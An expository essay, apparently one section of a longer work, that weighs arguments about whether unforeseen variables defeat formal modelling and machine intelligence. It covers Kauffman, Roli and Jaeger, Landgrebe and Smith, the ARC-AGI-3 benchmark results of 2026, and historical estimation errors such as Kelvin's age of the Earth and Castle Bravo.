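In 1973 the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber, both at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They called problems of social policy "wicked", meaning stubborn and treacherous, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as solving an equation or winning a game of chess. Of the ten properties they gave, five bear on whether a planner can list the possibilities beforehand:

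- A wicked problem has no definitive formulation.
- It has no stopping rule, so planners can't tell when they have analysed it enough.
- Nobody can list all its possible solutions, or all the measures that planners may use.
- Each wicked problem is essentially unique.
- People can explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines what kind of solution they look for.

Suppose a council wants to relieve a congested street. To assess widening the road, its planners need traffic counts and land prices. To assess a toll, they need to know what drivers earn and whether they could travel at other times. To assess moving a school, they need to know where the pupils live. The planners can't gather all the relevant facts before thinking of solutions, because which facts are relevant depends on the solutions they are considering. A new proposal at a public meeting can add variables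 to a study that looked complete. Rittel and Webber made a similar point about street crime. People blame it on too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and each diagnosis implies a different remedy.

Once the council has settled on three proposals, its planners can list the variables they need to compare them, though they may still miss some. Rittel and Webber also overstated the difference between planning and science. The early students of gases had no ready-made formulation either, and Longo and colleagues count inventing the right space among a physicist's major challenges. The clearer difference is that physicists can reuse pressure, volume and temperature for the next flask of gas once they have found them, while the variables that explained congestion in one city may not include its causes in another.

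### Why an endless list can have a short description

Each of these arguments gives good reason to doubt that anyone can write a complete list. Kauffman draws a larger conclusion, that no mathematical description could cover what evolution will produce. His reasoning in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* runs roughly as follows:

1. The number of uses of a screwdriver is indefinite. People can use one to drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or spear a fish.
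2. Unlike the whole numbers, these uses have no natural order.
3. So no algorithm can list them all.
4. A molecule in a bacterium can acquire a new use in the same way, and natural selection can preserve it.
5. So nobody can state in advance the variables that evolution will make relevant, or write equations for them.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. English sentences are also endless in number and have no natural order, but a computer could print every possible string of letters and spaces, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. The list would eventually include every description of a screwdriver's use that anyone will ever write in English, along with a vast amount of gibberish.

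A description can cover things that nobody has listed. For example, a grammar might have two rules: "the fish floats" is a sentence, and putting "Ann thinks that" in front of any sentence makes another sentence. These rules exclude gibberish but describe infinitely many sentences, nearly all of which nobody has ever written. Anyone can use the rules to check whether a given string belongs.

Proteins are a biological example. Longo and colleagues point out that the universe would need 10³⁹ times its present age to make every protein of 200 amino acids once, even if all its 10⁸⁰ particles made proteins at the fastest conceivable rate. (On those assumptions the figure should be nearer 10¹¹⁹, which strengthens their point.) Yet the phrase "any chain of 200 amino acids" describes the entire set. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*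 (2025) uses the term "effectively open-ended" for evolution with so many possible combinations that one would expect new ones to keep appearing over geological ages.

Kauffman's *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) states the disputed step most plainly. It concludes that because nobody can list or deduce the uses of an object, no mathematics based on set theory can be used to deduce the evolution of life. But Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that nobody can list the real numbers, and mathematicians routinely prove theorems about the set of all real numbers. A set needs only a definite rule for what belongs to it, not a list of its members.

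Kauffman and his co-authors have made claims of different strengths. The preprint of *The world is not a theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) ruled out any mathematical theory of "affordances", the opportunities for use that things offer to an organism. The published version ruled out only theories based on set theory, which is a slightly weaker claim because mathematicians can express almost all their work in set theory. *Biocosmology* (2022) falls back on a more modest claim, that writing laws to predict how biological complexity develops is "at the very least" a "pragmatic impossibility".

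A description in terms of physics can also cover a swim bladder without mentioning one. Fish tissue is roughly 7% denser than fresh water. If gas of negligible weight fills a fraction *f* of the fish's volume, the fish neither sinks nor rises when 1.07 × (1 − *f*) = 1, which makes *f* about 6.5%. Anyone who knew the densities could have worked this out before any fish had a swim bladder. In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, a 2026 interview, Kauffman says that nobody can deduce the swim bladder from the use of lungs for breathing. That is true, but one can deduce how a sac of gas affects a fish's buoyancy from the sac's volume and the densities of the fish's tissue and the water.

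### What the description leaves out

Kauffman could reply that whoever does this calculation has already thought of asking about buoyancy. A description of every atom in the fish would include the sac's volume, but also its colour and the sound it makes when tapped. The description would not show which of these properties will one day help the fish survive, since "use", as Kauffman points out, is not a term in physics.

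Longo and colleagues also explain why they expect no short rule to do the marking. Physicists can describe infinite spaces in a few words because those spaces have symmetries. Ordinary space, for example, has the same geometry at every point and in every direction. Living things keep changing their organisation, so in Longo and colleagues' view they have no lasting symmetry that would allow a short description. But some short descriptions don't depend on symmetry. The two rules about Ann and the fish work without symmetry because they can be applied again and again. Longo and colleagues write only that a complete description of biological niches "seems to be incompressible", and they don't prove it.

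The reply about relevance is stronger, although Kauffman's own definition of function weakens it. If a function is an effect that helps keep an organism alive, researchers could test for one in a sufficiently detailed simulation by removing the sac and checking whether the fish die sooner. Nobody could run such a simulation for all of life, but that is a practical limit.

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, works out mathematically how much of the reply still holds if we assume a complete list of microscopic states. A large-scale description groups together states whose differences don't matter for the purpose at hand. The delivery robot's eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, from one group of eight to eight groups of one. For any finite number of states, someone could in principle list every grouping. If the system also follows fixed rules, it must eventually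 repeat itself, and by then an observer would have seen every grouping that will ever be needed. With infinitely many states, there are more groupings than any list can hold, though most of them correspond to nothing physical.

Palessandro then describes a system in which the list of candidate variables is complete, but it can still be impossible to tell which ones are relevant. The system has one visible bit and an endless row of hidden ones, and at each step a rule may copy a hidden bit into the visible one. To predict the visible bit, an observer needs to know only the hidden bits that the rule will copy. If the rule copies them in order, the observer can tell when each will matter. But another rule copies hidden bit number *n* only if program number *n* eventually stops, and by Turing's theorem, no general method can tell which bits will ever matter.

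This supports Kauffman against the simplest form of the grammar objection, since a complete vocabulary doesn't guarantee that anyone can pick out the relevant words. But like Moore's particle, the system depends on infinite detail and a question with no time limit, and nobody has shown that organisms evolve by such a rule. For a finite system with known, fixed rules, Palessandro finds no obstacle in principle, though the search might take more time, memory or energy than anyone has.

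Suppose engineers give a robot a camera with a million pixels, each of which can take 256 shades of grey. The camera can record 256 to the power of one million different images, and many of them show a street with a trench across it, although nobody listed trenches. The engineers, or a learning procedure, must still find a way to distinguish a trench from a shadow of the same shape. And if frost has chilled the battery overnight, the picture may not show it.

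## Whether machines can act in situations nobody listed

A camera can record a trench that nobody listed, but the robot must still work out that the trench matters and what to do about it. Some biologists and philosophers argue that no computer program could ever do this in general. A group of machine learning researchers makes the milder argument that the field's usual mathematics does not account for the problem, and that a method borrowed from evolution might help. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions for AI systems, released a test that bears on these arguments. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of computer games that come with no rules and no stated goal. The leading models scored under 1% at first, and by November one had scored 100%.

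### An engine block and a coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, turn Kauffman's claim about screwdrivers into an argument about computers. They are interested in improvisation, such as plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape. By an algorithm they mean any procedure that a Turing machine could run, which covers every program on an ordinary computer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

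1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
2. To improvise is to find a use that one did not know before.
3. A program works from an "ontology", a stock of objects, properties and operations that its designers supply. It can only combine these and draw conclusions from them.
4. So a program can find a new use only if its ontology already implies that use.
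5. Organisms, from bacteria to people, do find new uses.
6. So no program can do everything that organisms do, and general intelligence is out of reach for computers as we know them.

Roli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to open coconuts. It has an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight, and throwing the nuts at the wall doesn't break them. Moving about at random, the robot may bump into the block and register that it is hard and has sharp corners. They ask how the robot could know that this fact is useful, while the fact that the block slides to the left is not. If the solution takes several such discoveries, the robot has no way to tell after the first one that it is getting closer. They conclude that it could succeed only by "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

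They concede, however, that a planning program could find the answer if it had three facts: the block has rigid, sharp corners; hitting a breakable thing against such a corner breaks it; and coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is about opening coconuts with an engine block. An engineer could have entered each for some other reason, and the program would then find a use nobody had listed, just as two rules of grammar cover sentences nobody has written. The same facts would let it use a kerb or an anvil.

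Roli and colleagues would say that the program discovered nothing new, because this use was implicit in the ontology. But everything a program does follows from its code and inputs, so if "implicit" covers all of that, no success by a program could count against the argument. People also rely on what they already know about hard corners and brittle shells.

Learning programs are harder to fit into the third step, because nobody writes out the concepts they use. Roli and colleagues reply that the designers still choose the variables in the data and the score that the program is trained to improve. They also consider that a sophisticated program might behave so much like an organism that nobody could tell the two apart, and admit that their argument might then have no practical importance. They answer that their theory explains more about living things, including how organisms maintain and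 repair themselves. That may be a good reason for a biologist to accept the theory, but a parcel delivery firm only needs a machine that behaves as required.

One of Roli and colleagues' illustrations is much less convincing now. They hold that no algorithm produces insights like those of the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through dark rooms and finding the light switch in each. Yet a program could in principle always have found any proof by checking every string of symbols in order of length. The obstacle was the time needed, which AI has greatly reduced. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Roli and colleagues could still point out that people had stated the problem precisely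 before any machine worked on it.

### Judging what is relevant

The philosopher and biologist Johannes Jaeger, who also worked on the coconut argument, later shifted it from finding uses to judging relevance. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give the example of two animals in the same water. To a paramecium, a single-celled creature, water is a thick syrup that it has to drill through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness and has to deal with currents and drag. Which properties of water are relevant depends on the animal as well as on the water. From cases like this they argue:

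1. Organisms live in a large world, in which any number of features might matter and few problems come well defined.
2. Before an organism can reason by rules, it has to pick out what is relevant and so turn a vague problem into a definite one.
3. What is relevant depends on the organism's goals.
4. Goals of one's own come from having to stay alive. A machine's goals come from outside.
5. A program exists in a small world that somebody has already made definite, so it never meets the problem of relevance.
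6. An organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities it perceives keep reshaping one another. No algorithm can fully capture a process that is circular in this way.
7. So agency and thought are not, at bottom, computation.

The first three steps are convincing, and they describe the delivery robot's trouble with frost quite well. But relevance to a goal doesn't depend on where the goal came from. Frost matters to a parcel's delivery whether the carrier is a courier who needs the wages or a robot that needs nothing. The fourth step may show that the robot doesn't care whether it arrives, but it doesn't show that the robot cannot find out what would stop it.

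Programs can also handle some circular problems. Herbert Simon's pollster had to publish a forecast that could change the votes it predicted, and simple algebra solved the problem. Roli and colleagues mention a closer case, the biologist Robert Rosen's diagram of the closed loop of processes by which an organism keeps itself going. Other researchers have since modelled this loop in an ordinary style of programming. Rosen claimed that no such model covers everything an organism might do, although somebody can always extend the model to fit a new behaviour. A designer could take this as a reason to build machines that extend their own models.

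Jaeger and colleagues also warn against confusing a simulation with the thing it simulates. This warning matters more for some processes than others. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a program that simulates choosing a route has chosen one. If they are right about consciousness, a delivery machine might experience nothing and still judge relevance well enough to deliver a parcel.

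### Landgrebe and Smith on modelling the brain

Jobst Landgrebe, who develops AI software, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from the mathematics of complex systems in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In outline:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the human brain and nervous system.
2. Such a system runs on a constant flow of energy, has no fixed boundary, and keeps changing both its parts and the ways they interact.
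3. So nobody can write equations that predict it adequately. Machine learning can't supply a model instead, because a sample of the system's past behaviour doesn't represent its future behaviour.
4. A computer can run only what somebody has put into mathematical form, directly or through a learning procedure.
5. To equal human intelligence, a machine would have to run an adequate model of the system that produces it.
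6. So no machine will equal human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can surpass people at narrow tasks such as chess. The third step of their argument resembles Kauffman's claim that evolution has no fixed set of variables, and it has some of the same weaknesses. But most of the criticism concerns the fifth step.

One critic, Simon (not Herbert Simon), replied that people cope with complex systems without modelling them fully. A baker decides how many loaves to make for Saturday without a theory of the customers' brains. If people can act intelligently among other people without such a theory, it isn't clear why a machine would need one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the baker manages because the baker has a brain, which the machine lacks. But this assumes that nothing simpler than a model of a brain could do the same job. The difficulty of modelling brains is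 not evidence for that assumption, just as the difficulty of modelling a bird's muscles is not evidence that aeroplanes can't fly.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, objected that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that a perfect model is out of reach with present mathematics, not that one is logically impossible. He added that machines may not need a perfect model, and that one could even be unhelpful. Weather models, for example, are incomplete, but their three-day forecasts are good enough to plan around.

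How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. The delivery robot put the chance of a blocked street at 10%. If the true chance were 5%, leaving at once would still be the right choice. On market days, though, the robot made the wrong choice because it relied on the same figure. Rapaport is right that imperfect models may be good enough, but somebody still has to find out whether a particular omission changes what the machine should do.

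### What reinforcement learning assumes

Lehman and colleagues accept that machines are fragile in open worlds but trace this to how researchers set up the problem. They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual formal description has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward for each step, and a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The program looks for a way of acting that maximises the expected value of

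*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The program can learn from experience without being given the probabilities beforehand. But the researchers assume that fixed probabilities exist and will still apply after training. An event outside *S* adds nothing to the expected value, so preparing for it doesn't raise that value. Suppose the delivery robot could carry a spare battery for no particular emergency. The extra weight would slow it down a little in every state of its model, and if the spare were useful in none of those states, the robot would learn to leave it behind.

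Evolution has no such formula, yet it has produced animals that thrive in places their ancestors never met. Lehman and colleagues give the examples of invasive species and of people, who can learn to drive in the United States and then drive a hire car in Britain. They credit a process they call diversify-and-filter, in which living things spread into many different forms, unforeseen events wipe some of them out, and the survivors diversify again. After many rounds, the surviving forms have come through a long series of unknown unknowns.

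A calculation shows how this could work even if nobody understands why. Suppose half of a firm's robot designs are sturdy, with a 90% chance of coping with any given surprise, and half are delicate, with a 50% chance. Nobody can tell them apart, so a design picked at random copes with 70% of surprises. The firm drops each design the first time it fails to cope with a surprise. After five surprises, 59% of the sturdy designs are left but only 3% of the delicate ones, so about 95% of the remaining designs are sturdy. A design picked at random from these would cope with the next surprise about 88% of the time.

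The calculation assumes that a design which copes with one surprise is more likely to cope with a different one. This fits spare battery capacity, which helps against frost, headwinds and long detours, but a sharper camera might help with trenches and do nothing about frost. The designs also have to differ in the parts that the surprise affects. If they all use the same battery, one cold night could stop them all. In the example, the filter removes 41% of the firm's good designs along with nearly all the bad ones. A city might accept such losses with parcel robots, but nobody would test power stations this way.

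Lehman and colleagues offer a direction for research, not a finished system, and Roli and colleagues would expect the research to fail. Roli and colleagues discuss Avida, a computer simulation in which digital creatures copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some evolved into parasites or predators, which surprised observers, but they could feed only on things the programmers had made edible. Roli and colleagues conclude that no simulated evolution can go beyond the possibilities its programmers defined. This objection applies mainly to simulations closed off from the world. Filtering robots on real streets would expose them to surprises that no programmer had defined.

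### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 belongs to a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began, all built on puzzles the test-taker has never seen. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can train a model on them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, says that a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a set of permitted actions at each step. It gets no list of objects, no rules, no goal, and no points along the way to show whether it is making progress. It has to act, see what changes, and guess how the game works and what counts as winning.

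To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is probably harder to beat than a typical participant's performance.

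The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with this baseline and combines the results across all games. A model gets 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. A model that wins by trying everything therefore gets a low score.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best verified score was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both released shortly after the launch. In early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%. That was briefly the record, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

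### How much memory explains

OpenAI thought that its low score came partly from the way ARC Prize ran the test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history instead of losing it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

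Chollet responded, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, by rejecting software that was built for this benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, while accepting general settings that every customer can use. This distinction also matters for the coconut argument, because software that specifies what kinds of object to expect in the games would supply part of the ontology.

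ARC Prize now reports results under both conditions. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, called a provider adapter, uses the memory features the model's maker designed, including reasoning that ARC Prize can't inspect.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
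| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Fable 5.2 leads when all models use the standard setup.

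TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the figures came from different setups. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.78%, an eightfold rise in two months. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with its memory features on and its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best score under the standard setup. The standard setup makes sense for comparing models, but the higher scores are better evidence of whether a machine can handle unfamiliar rules, because anyone who puts a machine to work can give it a memory.

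Good results don't require the largest models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a freely available model on a single graphics card without an internet connection. The system tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about a game's rules, then records in files which guesses it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Frieder did not train it on the test games, so whatever it learned about a particular game was in the model's working context and those files.

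### How Astra modelled the games

GPT-6 Astra's notes show how it turned coloured cells into something it could plan with. In one game, it recorded the level, how far a hub had turned, the current length of several coloured parts, and which spot on the grid controlled each operation. It wrote plans as ordered steps, such as lengthening one part, then shortening another. ARC Prize describes the result as a compact symbolic model in a shorthand that Astra made up as it went along.

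In a separate test Astra could also write and run programs. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against its observations. The human participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize doesn't compare these results with theirs.

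Zeng and colleagues had made models work this way deliberately. Their software has a model decide which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties to track. The model then writes the game's rules as a program that it can test against earlier moves. By their own measurement, the software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from about 13% to 95% without changing the model itself. The public games are easier to prepare for than the hidden ones, and the software also reran games that went badly on a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Even so, a gain of that size suggests that Sol already had much of the ability it needed and lacked a good procedure for using it.

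With its memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The benchmark's makers had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines, even after machines could win. ARC Prize observes that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person, and that brute-force methods still need many more actions.

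ARC Prize does not regard Astra as having reached general intelligence, and stresses that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. Each game is a closed world in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, welcomed Astra's notes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). But he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release another test in early 2027 that will require genuinely new ideas.

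### Which premises survive

Nobody gave Astra a list of the objects in these games, so the claim that a program can use only the concepts its designers supply looks much weaker than it did in 2022. Roli and colleagues could answer that the hub and its moving parts were already implicit in the grid. A grid of 4,096 cells in 16 colours has 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible pictures, or about 10⁴⁹³², and every screen of every game is one of them. But every view of a trench is also one of the possible pictures from a robot's camera. If a program can find anything its inputs can show, the argument no longer rules out a robot coping with a trench that nobody listed.

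The games are also strong evidence against the idea that a program without a ready-made solution must rely on blind luck. A random search through unfamiliar rules would take far more actions than a person needs, but Astra took about half as many as a person. Like the coconut robot, it got no points for partial progress, but it could check whether a guess about the rules had correctly predicted the next screen, which gave it feedback long before it won.

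The games come without stated goals, so a model has to select the relevant cells before it has worked out what counts as winning. This is a small version of the problem of relevance, which Jaeger and colleagues say programs never encounter. Astra's success does not affect their claim that only living things have goals of their own, since Astra played only because people had set it to. It also leaves open whether anyone could model a brain or an economy. But it weakens the claim that a machine must emulate the human nervous system to match people at an unfamiliar task.

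Lehman and colleagues' worry still mostly holds. A model starting one of these games can infer that there are rules it has not found, so the rules are known unknowns from the first move, and it can spend its early actions looking for them. The delivery robot on a frosty morning has no such cue, because its battery gauge reads the same as on a mild day. A program like the one Astra wrote to check its predictions could help, because it could detect that the battery was draining faster than predicted, even without a variable for frost. But by then the robot may be halfway down the street with too little charge to get back.

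## Confident scientific estimates that left something out

Frost strands the delivery robot because its engineers never thought to include temperature. Leading scientists have made similar omissions with far more data and higher stakes. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at a small fraction of the true figure, American bomb designers predicted less than half of a hydrogen bomb's actual yield, and NASA's software flagged real readings of the Antarctic ozone hole as suspect. Most of the measurements in these cases were sound, and the errors came mainly from assumptions about things people had not measured.

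### Kelvin's cooling clock

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, better known as Lord Kelvin, estimated how long ago the Earth's molten surface turned solid in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*.

Rock gets hotter with depth, so heat must be escaping from below. Kelvin assumed the Earth began as solid rock, close to its melting point throughout, with a surface that cooled almost at once. At first only a thin layer is cold, and the temperature rises steeply just beneath it. As the cold layer thickens, the temperature rises more gradually with depth, so the steepness of the rise can be used to work out how long the Earth has been cooling.

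Heat takes four times as long to travel twice as far. The gradient, meaning the rise in temperature per foot of depth, therefore halves whenever the age quadruples. Kelvin's own figures were 2°F per foot after 10,000 years, 1°F after 40,000 and half a degree after 160,000. The general rule is *G* = *T*/√(πκ*t*), which rearranges to

*t* = *T*²/(πκ*G*²).

Here *t* is the age, *T* is how much hotter the rock was at the start than the surface is now, and *G* is the gradient today. The diffusivity κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took 7,000°F for *T*, his figure for melting rock. For κ he used 400 square feet per year, based on rocks near Edinburgh, and for *G* he used 1°F per 50 feet:

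*t* = 7,000² / (π × 400 × 0.02²) ≈ 97.5 million years.

Kelvin estimated that the Earth's crust solidified 98 million years ago. But the rate at which temperature rises with depth varied between places, from one degree in 110 feet to one degree in 15, and he admitted that scientists were "very ignorant" of how high temperatures affect rock's ability to conduct heat. He therefore allowed a range of 20 million to 400 million years.

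By 1897, in *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, Kelvin had narrowed his estimate of the Earth's age to between 20 and 40 million years, and probably much nearer 20. He relied on better experiments by Carl Barus, who had found that diabase, a rock similar to basalt, is fully liquid at about 1,200°C. Kelvin had earlier used 7,000°F (3,871°C). The formula squares this temperature, so the correction alone divides the age by about ten. Rock melts at a higher temperature under pressure. After allowing for this, the geologist Clarence King arrived at 24 million years, and Kelvin's own calculation gave a similar age.

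The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, which is eleven times the top of Kelvin's first range and more than a hundred times the top of his second. Over thirty-five years, Kelvin had used better measurements to narrow his estimate, but the narrower range was further from the true age.

### The assumptions behind the formula

England, Molnar and Richter, in American Scientist (2007), find that Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because of his assumptions, not his numbers. He assumed that the Earth was rigid, with the same physical properties throughout and no undiscovered source of energy. With modern values, his formula still gives between 24 million and 96 million years.

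Kelvin had considered an internal source of heat. The geologist Charles Lyell had suggested that underground chemical reactions might recharge themselves in an endless cycle, which Kelvin compared to a clock that winds itself. Kelvin thought slow chemical heating at great depth was "extremely improbable", though not impossible, and preferred the simpler picture of a warm, inert body cooling.

The estimate for the Earth also seemed to have independent support. The only plausible source of the Sun's energy then known was gravity pulling its matter together, and Kelvin calculated that this could have kept it shining for no more than 100 million years. King wrote that the agreement between the ages of the Sun and the Earth "certainly strengthens the physical case". Both ages were wrong, and their agreement was a coincidence. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet, and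 the estimate for the Earth failed for a different reason.

### Perry's objection

Many geologists thought the Earth was much older than Kelvin had calculated, but few could offer a calculation of their own. In 1867 he asked the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay whether geological history might have lasted ten billion years. Ramsay said yes, and added that he could no more understand the physicists' reasons than Kelvin could understand the geologists'. The estimates geologists did make were extremely imprecise. Joseph Jukes, for example, thought the erosion of the Weald in southern England could have taken anywhere from 3 million to 30 billion years. Most geologists eventually settled for Kelvin's 100 million. *Geological Time*, a newspaper report from 1895, quotes the geologist Archibald Geikie's complaint that physicists then kept reducing that figure, as remorseless as King Lear's daughters.

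John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, accepted Kelvin's arithmetic but examined his premises. Kelvin had assumed that heat spreads equally well at every depth. Perry proposed that heat moves more easily in the deep interior, for instance because the interior is partly fluid and circulates like water in a heated pan. This circulation, called convection, keeps bringing hot rock to the underside of a thin, cold, solid lid, which stops the lid from thickening.

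If the lid is 50 kilometres thick and the rock beneath it stays near 1,500°C, the temperature rises by about 30°C per kilometre through the lid, which is close to Kelvin's figure of 36°C. This gradient lasts as long as the interior stays hot, so nobody can work out the Earth's age from the gradient alone. England and colleagues calculate that a lid of this thickness fits the measured gradients at any age up to two or three billion years.

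Perry first tried to persuade Kelvin in private, then published his argument in *Nature* in January 1895. Kelvin, in *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895), answered only the suggestion that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. He cited experiments in which, as temperature rose, conductivity hardly changed in basalt and marble and fell in rock salt and quartz. These results counted against one version of Perry's argument but had no bearing on convection, which Kelvin did not mention. Others considered the matter almost settled, and *On the Age of the World* (1895) reports that the experiments made it "almost certain" that the evidence did not support Perry's hypothesis.

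Kelvin had good reason to reject a fluid interior, because the Earth's response to tides shows that it is as rigid as steel to a great depth. Perry replied that rock might be rigid over hours and still flow over millions of years. He alluded to one of Kelvin's own demonstrations, in which a layer of shoemaker's wax had corks beneath it and bullets on top. The wax seemed solid, but within a year the corks had risen through it and the bullets had sunk to the bottom. Kelvin used the wax to illustrate the ether, which physicists then thought carried light, and apparently never applied the idea to rock.

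In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* (1899), the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin attacked a different premise, Kelvin's "very sure assumption" that white-hot liquid once covered the Earth. Chamberlin pointed out that if the Earth had grown slowly from falling meteorites, the heat of each impact could have escaped before the next, and the surface need never have melted. He warned against "an elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises". The warning was sound, although later evidence for a molten early Earth favours Kelvin on this premise. Chamberlin also suspected, correctly, that atoms might contain enormous energies that could help to power the Sun.

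### Why radioactivity was not the main error

The usual explanation for Kelvin's mistake about the Earth's age is that he did not know about radioactivity. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed in 1903 that radioactive decay releases heat. The following year, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a London audience that included Kelvin that Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age applied only if no one discovered a new source of heat.

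England and colleagues test this explanation by adding the missing heat to Kelvin's model. Radioactive decay supplies about half the heat now leaving the Earth. Most of this radioactive heat comes from the mantle, which is 2,900 kilometres thick, but conduction can bring up heat from only the outermost 100 kilometres in 100 million years. That shell is about 5% of the mantle's volume. If the radioactive elements were evenly distributed, the shell would supply about 2.5% of the heat flow, and correcting the temperature gradient for this heat would lengthen Kelvin's estimate by roughly 5%. England and colleagues report that a careful calculation, allowing for the uneven distribution, still rules out ages above 100 million years.

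The main thing missing from Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was convection. Adding convection to the model raises the possible age to billions of years even without radioactivity, which made little difference to the answer.

Radioactivity did let geologists find the right age. Radioactive elements decay at known rates, so geologists can date a rock from the proportions of these elements and their products, and this method had settled the Earth's age by the mid-twentieth century. England and colleagues argue that ignoring Perry also delayed acceptance of continental drift, because its opponents insisted that solid rock could not flow.

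### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had predicted an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached about 15 million, two and a half times as much. The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, which are forms of the element with different atomic weights. The designers had assumed one of them was inert, but it added greatly to the explosion.

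Perry had to propose a process that nobody could observe, but the bomb designers knew the second isotope was there. They had listed every ingredient but were wrong about how one of them affected the result, much as the robot's engineers were wrong to treat low batteries and blocked streets as unrelated. Weighing the ingredients more carefully would not have exposed the mistake. Secrecy also kept the calculation from outside physicists who might have questioned it.

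The error became obvious within moments, but too late to protect the people downwind. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat that had stayed outside the declared danger zone. One of the crew died that September.

### The ozone hole and the satellite's expected range

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Scientists measure the total amount overhead in Dobson units; 100 units would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ordinary surface pressure and 0°C. By the early 1980s, they expected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and as solvents, to destroy a little of this ozone. NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the predicted worldwide loss was only about 1% per decade. Researchers expected to see the first signs of loss about 40 kilometres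 up, where there is little ozone.

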